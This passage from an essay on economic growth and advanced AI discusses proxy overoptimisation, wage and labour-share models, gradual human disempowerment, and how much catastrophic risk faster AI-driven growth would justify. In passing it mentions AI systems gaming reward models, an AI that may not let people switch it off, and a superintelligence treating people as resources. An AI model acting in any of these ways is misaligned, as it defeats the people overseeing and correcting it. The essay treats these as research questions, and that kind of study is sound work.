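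This suggests that growth and welfare have risen together for two centuries partly because people weren't especially good at raising output at the expense of everything else. Advanced AI could change this even if nobody's goals changed. A company that now employs a few lawyers to look for gaps in the pollution rules might instead run a thousand AI systems on the task around the clock.

### Why expect a proxy to fail at all?

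A proxy can also understate progress towards a goal. Suppose a proxy U and a goal V agree in familiar conditions, but V falls behind when people optimise for U. A different goal, V′ = 2U − V, also agrees with U in familiar conditions but pulls ahead whenever V falls behind. If U is 10 and V is 7, V′ is 13. So for every goal that falls behind when people optimise for a proxy, there is another that does better than the proxy indicates. Some AI researchers call this the reverse Goodhart problem. An argument that the pursuit of growth will hurt people therefore needs a claim about what people value, because the mathematics alone doesn't make either outcome more likely.

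Growth has often resembled the second case. By Jones and Klenow's measure, welfare grew about a percentage point a year faster than income. The inventions in Trammell's examples also benefit people more than real GDP shows.

The best reason to expect harm is that resources are limited, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes. An omitted feature is at risk if it competes with output for the same land, time or attention. Leisure competes with output for time, and the farmland around growing Chinese cities competed with it for land. Knowledge of how to treat diarrhoea with sugar and salt doesn't compete with output because it uses almost no resources, and richer economies may produce more such knowledge. So we should expect growth to threaten some omitted features and improve others.

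### How economies differ from trained AI systems

The most obvious difference is that an economy has no single optimiser trying to turn every last bit of leisure into output. But the theorem about omitted features concerns only the end state of optimisation, and competition can lead there without anyone intending it. A factory that pays to filter its smoke has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and may lose customers to it. Verdon and bayeslord describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources, which makes the analogy with AI closer. If they are right, they have more reason to worry about the theorems on powerful optimisers than people who see markets as disorganised do.

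Real economies are far from that end point. People run family businesses at a loss, refuse overtime and give money away. Neth accepts that such a lack of control might prevent a proxy from failing, but thinks it would be unwise to count on it. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the process takes.

Prices are a more important difference. Suppose people can buy both x and y in the example. At (4, 2), the resources for a little more x could instead produce about four times as much y, which people value just as highly. A firm that switched to y would make more money, and others would follow until the economy had 3.32 of each, the best possible combination. Whatever has a price is part of what firms are maximising, so when it grows scarce, somebody can profit by supplying it.

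Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a remedy in which someone keeps changing the proxy so that it always covers the features on which extra resources would do the most good and the least good, while the robot leaves the other features unchanged. They prove that this leads to the best state. Neth replies that someone would have to measure every feature in turn, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Prices come closer to doing this than any planner has, but only for things that people can own and sell. Prices also give more weight to the wishes of people with more money. For unpriced harms such as smoke, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's original theorem still holds.

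Voters can correct some of what prices miss, and their corrections can save many lives, as American rules on coal smoke did. This process resembles retraining a reward model on new human judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such retraining can slow overoptimisation, though the gains shrink with each round. But companies can lobby governments and advertise to voters, whereas the chatbot in Gao and colleagues' experiment could not influence the large model that judged it.

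The damage from over-optimising a proxy is harder to undo in an economy than in an AI model. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if they discover that it was at its best after 240 steps, they can go back to that copy. Economies have no saved copies, so nobody can return the Aral Sea to its state in 1960, before irrigation shrank it.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's most workable remedy is "chill optimization", in which you maximise the best proxy you have until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This only requires knowing whether welfare is rising or falling, not measuring it precisely. The rule won't find the best state, but in the example, the society that started at (3, 3) would stop with welfare near 6.58 instead of falling to 4.25. For an AI system, the rule also requires that the system let people switch it off, and Neth recognises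 that it may not.

In practice, people can take a long time to notice that things are getting worse and to find out why. Case and Deaton reported the rise in deaths among middle-aged white Americans more than a decade after it began, and economists still dispute its causes. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI should set a limit beforehand, with a safety margin. A preset limit makes sense for irreversible harms, such as losing control of a powerful AI system. For reversible harms, it may give up large gains for little benefit, and Neth's rule looks better.

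Effective accelerationists distrust anyone with the power to apply either rule. They think planners know too little and are too easy to corrupt, and that competition corrects errors better. Much of this is right. A diner who has a bad meal doesn't go back, and if enough people do the same, the restaurant closes. In effect, customers apply Neth's rule millions of times a day. Each judges only her own case, which she knows better than any ministry could, and nobody has to measure national welfare.

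But competition corrects an error only if the people hurt by the error can withdraw their money. The Memphis residents who breathe exhaust from Southaven aren't the data centre's customers. A student can leave TikTok, but she is worse off if she leaves while her friends stay. Competition also removes a firm only after it fails, which is too late if the failure also ruins its customers and competitors.

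Neth's rule also requires much less of a government than central planning does. Officials didn't need to know the ideal amount of coal smoke to see that the existing amount was killing people. The rule also lets people try a technology first, unlike the precautionary principle, which Andreessen's manifesto attacks for requiring evidence that a technology is safe before anyone uses it. An accelerationist could accept the rule without abandoning markets, but would have to let somebody decide when to stop.

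### The "economic alignment problem"

Post-growth scholars want rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy devoted to growth will tend to produce misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what people want. The economy rewards companies for profit and speed, so competing AI companies have reason to neglect safety. O'Neill and colleagues also think that developing human-level AI in such an economy would amount to training it to pursue endless growth, and that in the worst case a superintelligent system would treat people as resources for its own expansion.

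The point about competition is persuasive, because a company that delays a product for safety tests bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. The claim about training is weaker. Developers don't reward chatbots for raising GDP, and the models in the experiments went wrong because of flaws in checklists and reward models. A charity or a state laboratory would have to use imperfect proxies too. The economic system could still influence which proxies developers choose, as it does when a company rewards a model for keeping people online.

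O'Neill and colleagues propose aiming for enough instead of the maximum, which economists call *satisficing*. They would set several thresholds, where exceeding one would not make up for missing another, and avoid pushing any single aim to an extreme. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". Its inner ring is the minimum that people need of things such as health and education, and its outer ring is the most pressure the planet can safely bear. They report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, while billions of people lack essentials.

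Satisficing works well in Neth's example. A society that aims for at least 3.5 of x and 3 of y can have both, and its total of at least 6.5 is close to the best possible. But it has to measure y to know whether it has enough, and if y were easy to measure, nobody would need x as a proxy. It can also be impossible to meet both thresholds. Reaching 3.5 of each would take 22.6 units of resources, and there are only 20. In the earlier energy study by Vogel, one of O'Neill's co-authors, no country met both thresholds.

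The threshold for "enough" also has to be fairly modest, because Kwa and colleagues showed that setting it very high gains nothing when errors are heavy-tailed.

Defenders of growth also worry that people will set a modest threshold too low because they base it on what countries have already achieved. A government in 1800 that aimed for enough might have set its target for child survival at seven in ten, because nobody had seen a country do much better. O'Neill and colleagues could reply that people can raise the thresholds as they learn what is possible, and that they are criticising growth as a goal in *wealthy* countries. But they also say that extra income doesn't significantly improve well-being once people have met their needs. Killingsworth and colleagues' data suggest that extra income still brings small improvements for most people, which a rich country would give up by aiming only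 for enough.

O'Neill and colleagues also suggest caps on resources, such as limits on the energy data centres use or on the computing power available for AI. A cap limits how hard anyone can optimise a proxy without requiring anyone to fix the proxy, so it fits Marklund and colleagues' hopeful result. But it would need frequent tightening, because at the rate of progress in methods that Ho and colleagues estimated, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of 64 times as much computing power after four years. A country that capped AI on its own might also fall behind. O'Neill and colleagues see a strong argument for an international institution to develop AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

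They answer the old objection that planners can't process enough information by suggesting that advanced AI might be able to. It could work out what people need and offer a range of policies, and citizens would choose among them by direct vote. That might solve the information problem, but it wouldn't address corruption, the other danger that effective accelerationists see in planning. The AI would also have to understand people's needs well enough to offer good options, which would require solving the alignment problem first. Otherwise, a single system that allocated an economy's resources would resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot much more closely than a market does.

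## Would growth still reach people if machines did the work?

Growth has reached most people through their wages. A country's output is also its income, and the labour share is the fraction of that income paid for work. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the American labour share at around 60% for over a century. People spend most of what they earn, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so economies have so far consisted mostly of people making things for other people.

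If we adjust pay and output for the same price changes, then

average pay = labour share × output per worker

When the labour share is steady, pay grows as fast as output per worker. If the share falls, pay grows more slowly than output per worker but can still rise. For example, if output per worker doubles while the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, average pay goes up by a third.

Andreessen relies on the theory that employers pay workers what their labour adds to output, and concludes that technology "drives wages up, not down". But technology can raise *average* output per worker without raising what one more worker adds. Suppose a warehouse replaces its 100 packers with robots and keeps ten people to watch them. Output per worker rises tenfold, but an eleventh watcher would add almost nothing. Wages then depend on how much other employers want to hire the 90 people who lost their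 jobs. Andreessen also appeals to "300 years of history", which is better evidence than the theory.

### Engels' pause

Those 300 years include a long period when wages lagged far behind output. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen's figures for Britain are:

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
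|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the 120 years, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold and wages 2.5-fold, so Andreessen is nearly right about the long run. But someone born in 1780 would have spent their whole working life in the pause.

Allen thinks the new machines made capital more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. In his model only owners of property save, so it took decades of reinvested profits to build the mills and railways that the new technology could use. Once capital had caught up, wages rose with productivity.

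Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, argues that the pause was much milder. He estimates that output per worker rose about 39% between 1780 and 1840, while wages rose 18% when adjusted using Allen's own price index. He also points out that workers' living costs moved differently from the prices of what they produced, because cotton cloth became much cheaper but workers spent much of their money on food. Measured against the prices of British output, wages roughly kept pace with productivity, and the labour share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

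If Crafts is right, machines didn't take income from workers as a group, although workers' living standards rose more slowly than output. The industrial revolution is also weak evidence for either optimism or pessimism about AI. By his figures, output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, so people had far longer to adjust than they would if machines became able to do most jobs within a decade or two.

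### Lost tasks and new ones

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain how the same technology can lower wages at one time and raise them at another. They treat production as a collection of tasks that people or machines can do. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises the three effects they distinguish. When a tractor takes over ploughing, the ploughman loses work (displacement). Food gets cheaper, so buyers have more to spend on things that other people make (productivity). New tasks also appear, such as repairing tractors (reinstatement).

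David Autor and his colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs of a kind that didn't exist in 1940. This supports Andreessen's view that technology broadens what people can usefully do.

But new jobs may not require new abilities. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It combines deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. A machine that can already do each of these could do the new job as soon as it exists. Reinstatement has protected workers because there was always something only people could do.

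### The labour share in 2026

The American labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to data going back to 1947 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). At today's output, workers earn 12–19% less than they would if the share were still in that range.

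Measured against gross domestic income, what workers received in pay and benefits dropped to 49.6% between July and September. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

AI can't have caused most of this decline, which began two decades before chatbots became popular. The economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the decline came from weaker bargaining power, earlier automation and changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). Direct evidence on AI and pay is mixed but mostly shows small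 effects. A 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Ruan, found that workers adopted chatbots rapidly but that their earnings and hours barely changed.

Spending on data centres may reach fewer workers once construction ends. The International Energy Agency expects about $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030. During construction, some of that money pays electricians and construction workers. A finished data centre needs few staff, so most of what it earns will go to its owners and suppliers.

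### What comparative advantage guarantees

Andreessen also expects comparative advantage to keep people employed. The theory is sound, but it guarantees less than he needs.

Suppose a translator can write one report a day or translate ten letters. A machine can write 100 reports a day or translate 200 letters. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to write a report, it could translate only two letters, while she could translate ten. She should therefore translate letters and buy any reports she wants. If machines are plentiful enough to do both jobs, a report costs the same as two letters. By trading, she gets five reports for a day's work instead of the one she could write herself.

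Now suppose that a day of machine time costs $20. A machine can translate a letter for 10 cents, so nobody will pay the translator more than that, and she earns $1 a day. That buys five reports at 20 cents each, but it won't pay her rent.

The economic historian Gregory Clark illustrates this with horses. Britain had over three million working horses in 1901, but far fewer after engines spread. Horses would always have been worth using at some wage, but that wage fell below the cost of feeding them.

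Trade guarantees that the translator is no worse off than she would be without machines, as long as she keeps the same land and tools. If she owns a farm, she can ignore the machines and grow her own food, but if she rents the land, a data centre may outbid her for it.

### A ceiling on pay

The translator's 10 cents is an example of a general limit on what people can earn once machines can do their work:

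pay for a task ≤ compute needed for the task × price of compute

where compute is the computing power that runs the AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives this limit for an economy in which AI can do every valuable kind of work. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour, and that a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do a lawyer's job. The machine then needs between 10 and 1,000 chips, which cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour has nothing to fear at the higher estimate but would have to cut her fee by more than 90% at the lower one.

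The ceiling also falls as tasks require less compute. If the requirement halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, the range after four years is 31 cents to $31. Restrepo assumes that these reductions eventually stop. In his model, the price of compute also stays above zero because there is always something else worth using it for. The ceiling therefore settles above zero, and a person whose work saves scarce compute still earns something.

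### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages might change as machines take over more work. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs to do each one. Over time, machines become able to do harder tasks. Output requires every task, so plenty of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. People also save part of their income and use it to build more machines.

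Wages depend on a race between automation and this building of capital. Labour remains scarce, and earns more than an equivalent amount of capital, as long as

share of tasks machines can do < K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in comparable units. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, people stay scarce until machines can do 91% of tasks. In one of their examples with that ratio, wages rise faster and faster until machines do about 80% of tasks, and then fall by about 85%. So 300 years of rising wages can't show that the fall won't come, since wages in this example rise fastest shortly before it does.

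They simulate four futures. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can.

| Scenario | Tasks machines learn | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
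| Bout of automation | Many quickly, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

After full automation, output grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years, but the wage stays at a little over a third of its starting level.

If some tasks always remain for people, faster automation is good for workers up to a point. With the values Korinek and Suh use, if machines take over up to 9% of the remaining tasks each year, long-run wages grow at twice that rate. Above 9%, faster automation slows wage growth because people can't build capital fast enough. Above 18%, wages collapse even though some tasks are never automated. An accelerationist could reasonably reply that automation is now far slower than 9% a year.

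Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. If something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if AI also speeds up research, the resulting technology raises the return on everything, including labour. If technology improved by 5% a year, wages would return to their starting level about 21 years after the collapse.

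### Restrepo's more hopeful answer

Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough compute, that compute keeps growing without limit, and that markets are competitive. He calls work "bottleneck" if growth requires it and "supplementary" if growth can continue without it. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because people do it more cheaply than compute.

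Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows at least as fast as compute. Wages don't keep up, so labour's share of income falls towards zero, at a rate that depends on how fast compute grows. That share can't exceed people's share of the combined computing capacity of brains and machines. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and eight billion brains at 8 × 10²⁵ or more. Computer capacity would therefore have to grow about 80,000-fold, or double about 16 times, before the limit on labour's share fell to a half. With the higher estimate for brains, it would have to double 23 times.

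Restrepo agrees with Korinek and Suh that output soars and the labour share collapses, but he proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A small cross-section of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as people did before, and earn their old wages. A competitive economy already uses everyone where they add most to output, so these workers must earn at least as much outside the zone.

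This conflicts with Korinek and Suh's result less than it seems to, because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute, and he leaves out ordinary machinery. Korinek and Suh start from an economy where machines already do about 61% of tasks and workers earn a premium for doing the rest. Full automation removes that premium and, in their basic model, returns wages to exactly what people would earn without machines. Wages can therefore fall by almost two-thirds without violating Restrepo's guarantee.

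Workers in the AI-free zone would also need the machinery they use today. If we set output per worker in Korinek and Suh's starting economy at 100, their figures imply:

| | Before | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 66 | 23 |
| Rent on the machinery each worker uses | 34 | 108 |
| Income of a worker who owns that machinery | 100 | 131 |

The zone's workers would produce 100 and owe 108 in rent, so they couldn't live in the old way unless they owned the machines. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if output depends on other scarce resources, but replies that wages and the returns to those resources would still rise together, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own no land or machinery, while everyone owns their own labour.

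### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that if machines did the work, people would lose influence as well as wages. Governments educate children partly because they need skilled workers, and they have extended political rights partly because they need taxpayers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. People can influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of their influence comes from being needed. We may underestimate this influence because no large society has ever been able to do without its people.

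Oil states are the closest existing parallel to an economy where machines do the work. A government that relies on oil revenue depends less on its citizens, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that relies on taxes from AI companies to face similar temptations, and they expect AI surveillance and automated weapons to make protest less effective.

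This can happen even if no AI system rebels. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Companies that profit from replacing people can also lobby against rules that would slow them down.

In the milder version, people get richer but control less. Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 1,000 while human consumption grows from 70 to 100. People consume more than before, but their share of output falls from 70% to 10%. In the worse version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable while GDP keeps rising.

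The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels but with no conscious beings, and called it a "Disneyland without children". Verdon might still count this society as a success, but Andreessen couldn't. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people would lose out whether or not the machines were conscious.

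The argument from dependence has exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. Pensioners no longer work, yet programmes for older people take about a third of American federal spending, largely because older people vote and their families care about them. So people can keep their influence without being economically useful, at least in a society where most other people still are. Nobody has tested whether votes would be enough to preserve that influence if almost no one's work were needed.

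Critics also question the timeline in *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their place in society. Mass unemployment might instead bring strikes, new governments or a collapse in investment. American towns have already begun to vote against data centres, though few of their complaints are about unemployment. But people have to resist while they still have the power to stop the process, and in the milder version they would be getting richer during that period, so they may see less reason to resist.

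### Sharing the returns

If capital earns nearly all the income, people could live on the income from capital they own. Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that owns everything, so it gets richer even as its wage collapses. Real ownership is far less equal. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns widely. Norway does something similar with its oil fund, which is worth over $300,000 per citizen. It would be much easier to set up such a fund before AI companies became immensely valuable than to take shares from their owners afterwards.

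Governments could also tax the income machines produce. At 18% growth a year, American GDP per person would rise from about $90,000 to $900,000 in 14 years, and a tax of 5% of GDP would then provide $45,000 for everyone. This may be the best reply to fears about wages, because growth would let governments fund generous payments with a low tax rate. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this merely shifts the problem to the state. People who live on a government payment can't threaten to strike if the government cuts it.

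Andreessen accepts a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, but he rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because it would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Kulveit and colleagues similarly compare disempowered humans to cattle on an industrial farm. Andreessen expects wages to keep rising, which would make the payment unnecessary. If wages collapsed instead, he would have to choose between the payment and widespread poverty, unless people already owned enough capital to live on.

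### Work that only people can do

Some buyers will always want a person to do the work. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since 1997, but fans still pay to watch people play. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough of this kind of work for humans, including the work of priests and judges, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Trammell's example of string quartets suggests that people could spend a lot on human work, since spending shifts towards whatever stays scarce.

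Restrepo doubts that many services are like this. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if you could have a tireless team of AI experts who knew you perfectly. In his model, enough compute can make up for any lack of human touch, so the ceiling on pay applies to therapists too. That seems plausible when patients want to get better, but less so when they want another person to care about them.

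Even so, few people make a living playing chess. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where people have different skills, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while most workers lose out. Also, if a few owners of compute had most of the income, everyone else's pay would depend on how many human cooks and musicians those owners wanted to hire.

### Who decides what the economy makes?

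A common objection is that companies need customers, so they can't prosper while everyone else grows poor. In a market economy, people also decide what gets made by choosing what to buy.

But a company doesn't need most people as customers. It can sell to wealthy owners, governments or other companies. A chip maker can sell to a data centre whose AI designs robots, and a mining company can buy those robots to dig up the metal for more chips. Consumers keep control of demand only in proportion to the money they have to spend.

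An automated economy could grow for a long time without serving consumers, because new chips, robots and data centres count towards GDP as investment. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, people eventually choose to invest 56% of output so that they can consume more later, and their consumption also grows by 18% a year. If AI systems or a handful of companies made that choice instead, the growth figures could look the same even if people never got to consume more. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions people still make.

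## How much catastrophic risk is faster growth worth?

Suppose two countries both grow by 3% a year, but one relies on a technology with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone who lives there. GDP doesn't measure that risk. Factory smoke makes some people ill now, but this technology harms nobody until the disaster happens. The second country has a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, and if it does, its growth record will look as good as the first country's. Similarly, an insurer that sells earthquake cover can report excellent profits until an earthquake happens.

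The worst danger of this kind is an existential catastrophe: human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many AI researchers fear that AI systems could cause one if they pursue the wrong goals and become too capable for people to stop. It could happen suddenly, unlike the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

We can learn little about such a risk from history, because only survivors can study it. Whether the yearly risk of extinction since 1945 was tiny or 3%, anyone alive to check would count zero extinctions. Philosophers disagree about how much we should infer from our own survival. Even if we treat it as ordinary evidence, eighty years is too short to prove much, since humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving that long even with a 1% yearly risk. The historical record also doesn't cover machines more capable than people.

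### The price of a tenfold rise in consumption

We can still ask how much risk a given rise in living standards would justify. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who built a welfare measure with Klenow, does this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). If death counts as zero, then

largest acceptable risk = 1 − (value of life without AI / value of life with AI)

Jones starts by valuing the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, which makes each remaining year worth about six times the average American's annual consumption. So present life is worth 6, in units where 1% more consumption is worth about 0.01.

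The value of a richer life depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, γ. If γ is 1, one more dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone who consumes ten times as much. If γ is 2, it is worth a hundredth as much. Writing c for consumption as a multiple of today's level, the value of life is

6 + log c, if γ = 1

7 − 1/c, if γ = 2

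A tenfold rise in consumption brings this to 8.3 in the first case and 6.9 in the second. The largest acceptable one-off risk of extinction is then 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%, and 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%. Other rises give:

| Rise in consumption | Acceptable risk if γ = 1 | Acceptable risk if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Thousandfold | 54% | 14% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of 100% | 14% |

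With γ = 2, life can never be worth more than 7, so no rise in consumption justifies a risk above about 14%. With γ = 1.5, the limit on acceptable risk is 25%. With γ = 1, people should accept almost certain extinction for a small chance of unlimited consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and much of macroeconomics uses values of γ above 1.

Killingsworth and colleagues found that happiness rises with the logarithm of income, which seems to favour γ = 1. But they surveyed employed Americans, so we can't infer from their data what a thousandfold rise in income would do. The formula also treats consumption as a single good, a weakness Trammell's example of string quartets illustrates. Inventions that give people new things to enjoy might raise the ceiling on welfare.

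On the other hand, the table overstates the acceptable risk because it assumes that consumption would not grow without AI. When Jones assumes ordinary growth of 2% a year, the largest acceptable risk for γ = 2 halves to 7.1%, because people would eventually have got much of the gain without taking the risk. If AI raises growth to 10% a year instead of delivering unlimited consumption at once, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%. With γ = 3, the two figures are 2.6% and 1.9%.

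Poorer people have reason to accept more risk. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to a 26% risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption, twice the risk that the average American should accept. But extinction would kill both of them, so they can't each choose their own level of risk.

### Forty years or none

In a simpler model, Jones asks how long people should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Using it for another year adds 10% to their consumption, but the risk lowers the expected value of their lives by 1%. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

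With γ = 1, people stop after forty years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With γ = 2, they stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, they should stop when a year of life is worth five times consumption. It is already worth six times consumption, so they should never start, even with γ = 1. Doubling the yearly risk can therefore change the answer from stopping after forty years to never starting. Nobody knows the actual risk, and Jones says he made up both risk figures as illustrations.

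The model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds this possibility, as well as growth that doesn't come from AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

### If AI also lengthens life

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. For an AI that raises growth to 10%, the largest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ = 3.

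Extra consumption soon loses its value, but in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as the one before. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans, a 50% risk of extinction leaves the expected number of years lived unchanged. Caring more about the future can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts future welfare much less and AI brings unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 falls to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same but rises to 91% if they double.

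These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that an AI good at raising output would also double lifespans, though Preston's results suggest that output and lifespans don't always rise together. The second is that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones points out that many people would disagree, since humanity can recover from losing 10% of people but not from extinction.

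### Crossing the slope quickly

The best argument for speed accepts that technology is dangerous. A hiker who has to cross a slope where rocks fall is safer running, because she spends less time in their way. Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, make a similar case for civilisation in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, then

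chance of survival = exp(−Σ yearly risk at each level × years spent at that level)

Suppose humanity faces a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe for a century, until better technology makes it safe. Its chance of survival is 61%. If technology develops twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the danger lasts only fifty years and the chance of survival rises to 78%. If technology never makes humanity safe, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, though faster growth may bring it sooner.

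Stagnation is the worst choice in this model because people stay exposed forever to the dangers they have already created. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1% a year as today's risk of catastrophe, and at that rate a stagnant world has an even chance of catastrophe within 700 years. Natural disasters are a much smaller threat, with less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any year, according to an estimate they cite.

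They also argue that growth makes people willing to give up more for safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable to them. A sensible government therefore gives up little consumption for safety at first and much more later, so the danger rises and then falls, as most of the pollutants did in Grossman and Krueger's study. In this model humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1, which is the same assumption that makes Jones cautious about AI.

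The effect may be small. In their illustrative simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival from today, and leaping forward ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

### When speed doesn't help

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Their example shows that if AI speeds up while safety research and legislation keep their old pace, acceleration can turn a good chance of survival into none.

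The hiker's slope is also the wrong picture if the danger comes from *developing* a technology. Suppose each major invention is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Inventing faster then doesn't change the chance of surviving a given number of inventions, and the only way to reduce the danger is to make fewer of them. If running two risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other, speed increases the danger. Advanced AI looks more like this case than like stockpiled nuclear weapons, though it could also be a continuing danger once it exists.

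A third difficulty is that governments may not behave sensibly. In an online discussion of the early draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. He and Elliott Thornley have since argued in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that even ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

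Faster, Please! presented their work in a post called *AI acceleration: the solution to AI risk*, which is a stronger claim than they make. In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it leads governments to impose heavy regulation on dangerous technology sooner. They add that if Andreessen thinks such regulation should always be light, their paper doesn't support him. In the abstract of their 2025 version, they write that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a serious argument against stagnation, but it also implies that there can be a speed above which faster growth increases the danger, a limit that effective accelerationists don't recognise.

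### 170,000 deaths a day

Delay can also lead to deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day and a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom, who did much to spread worry about AI, makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient.

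People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

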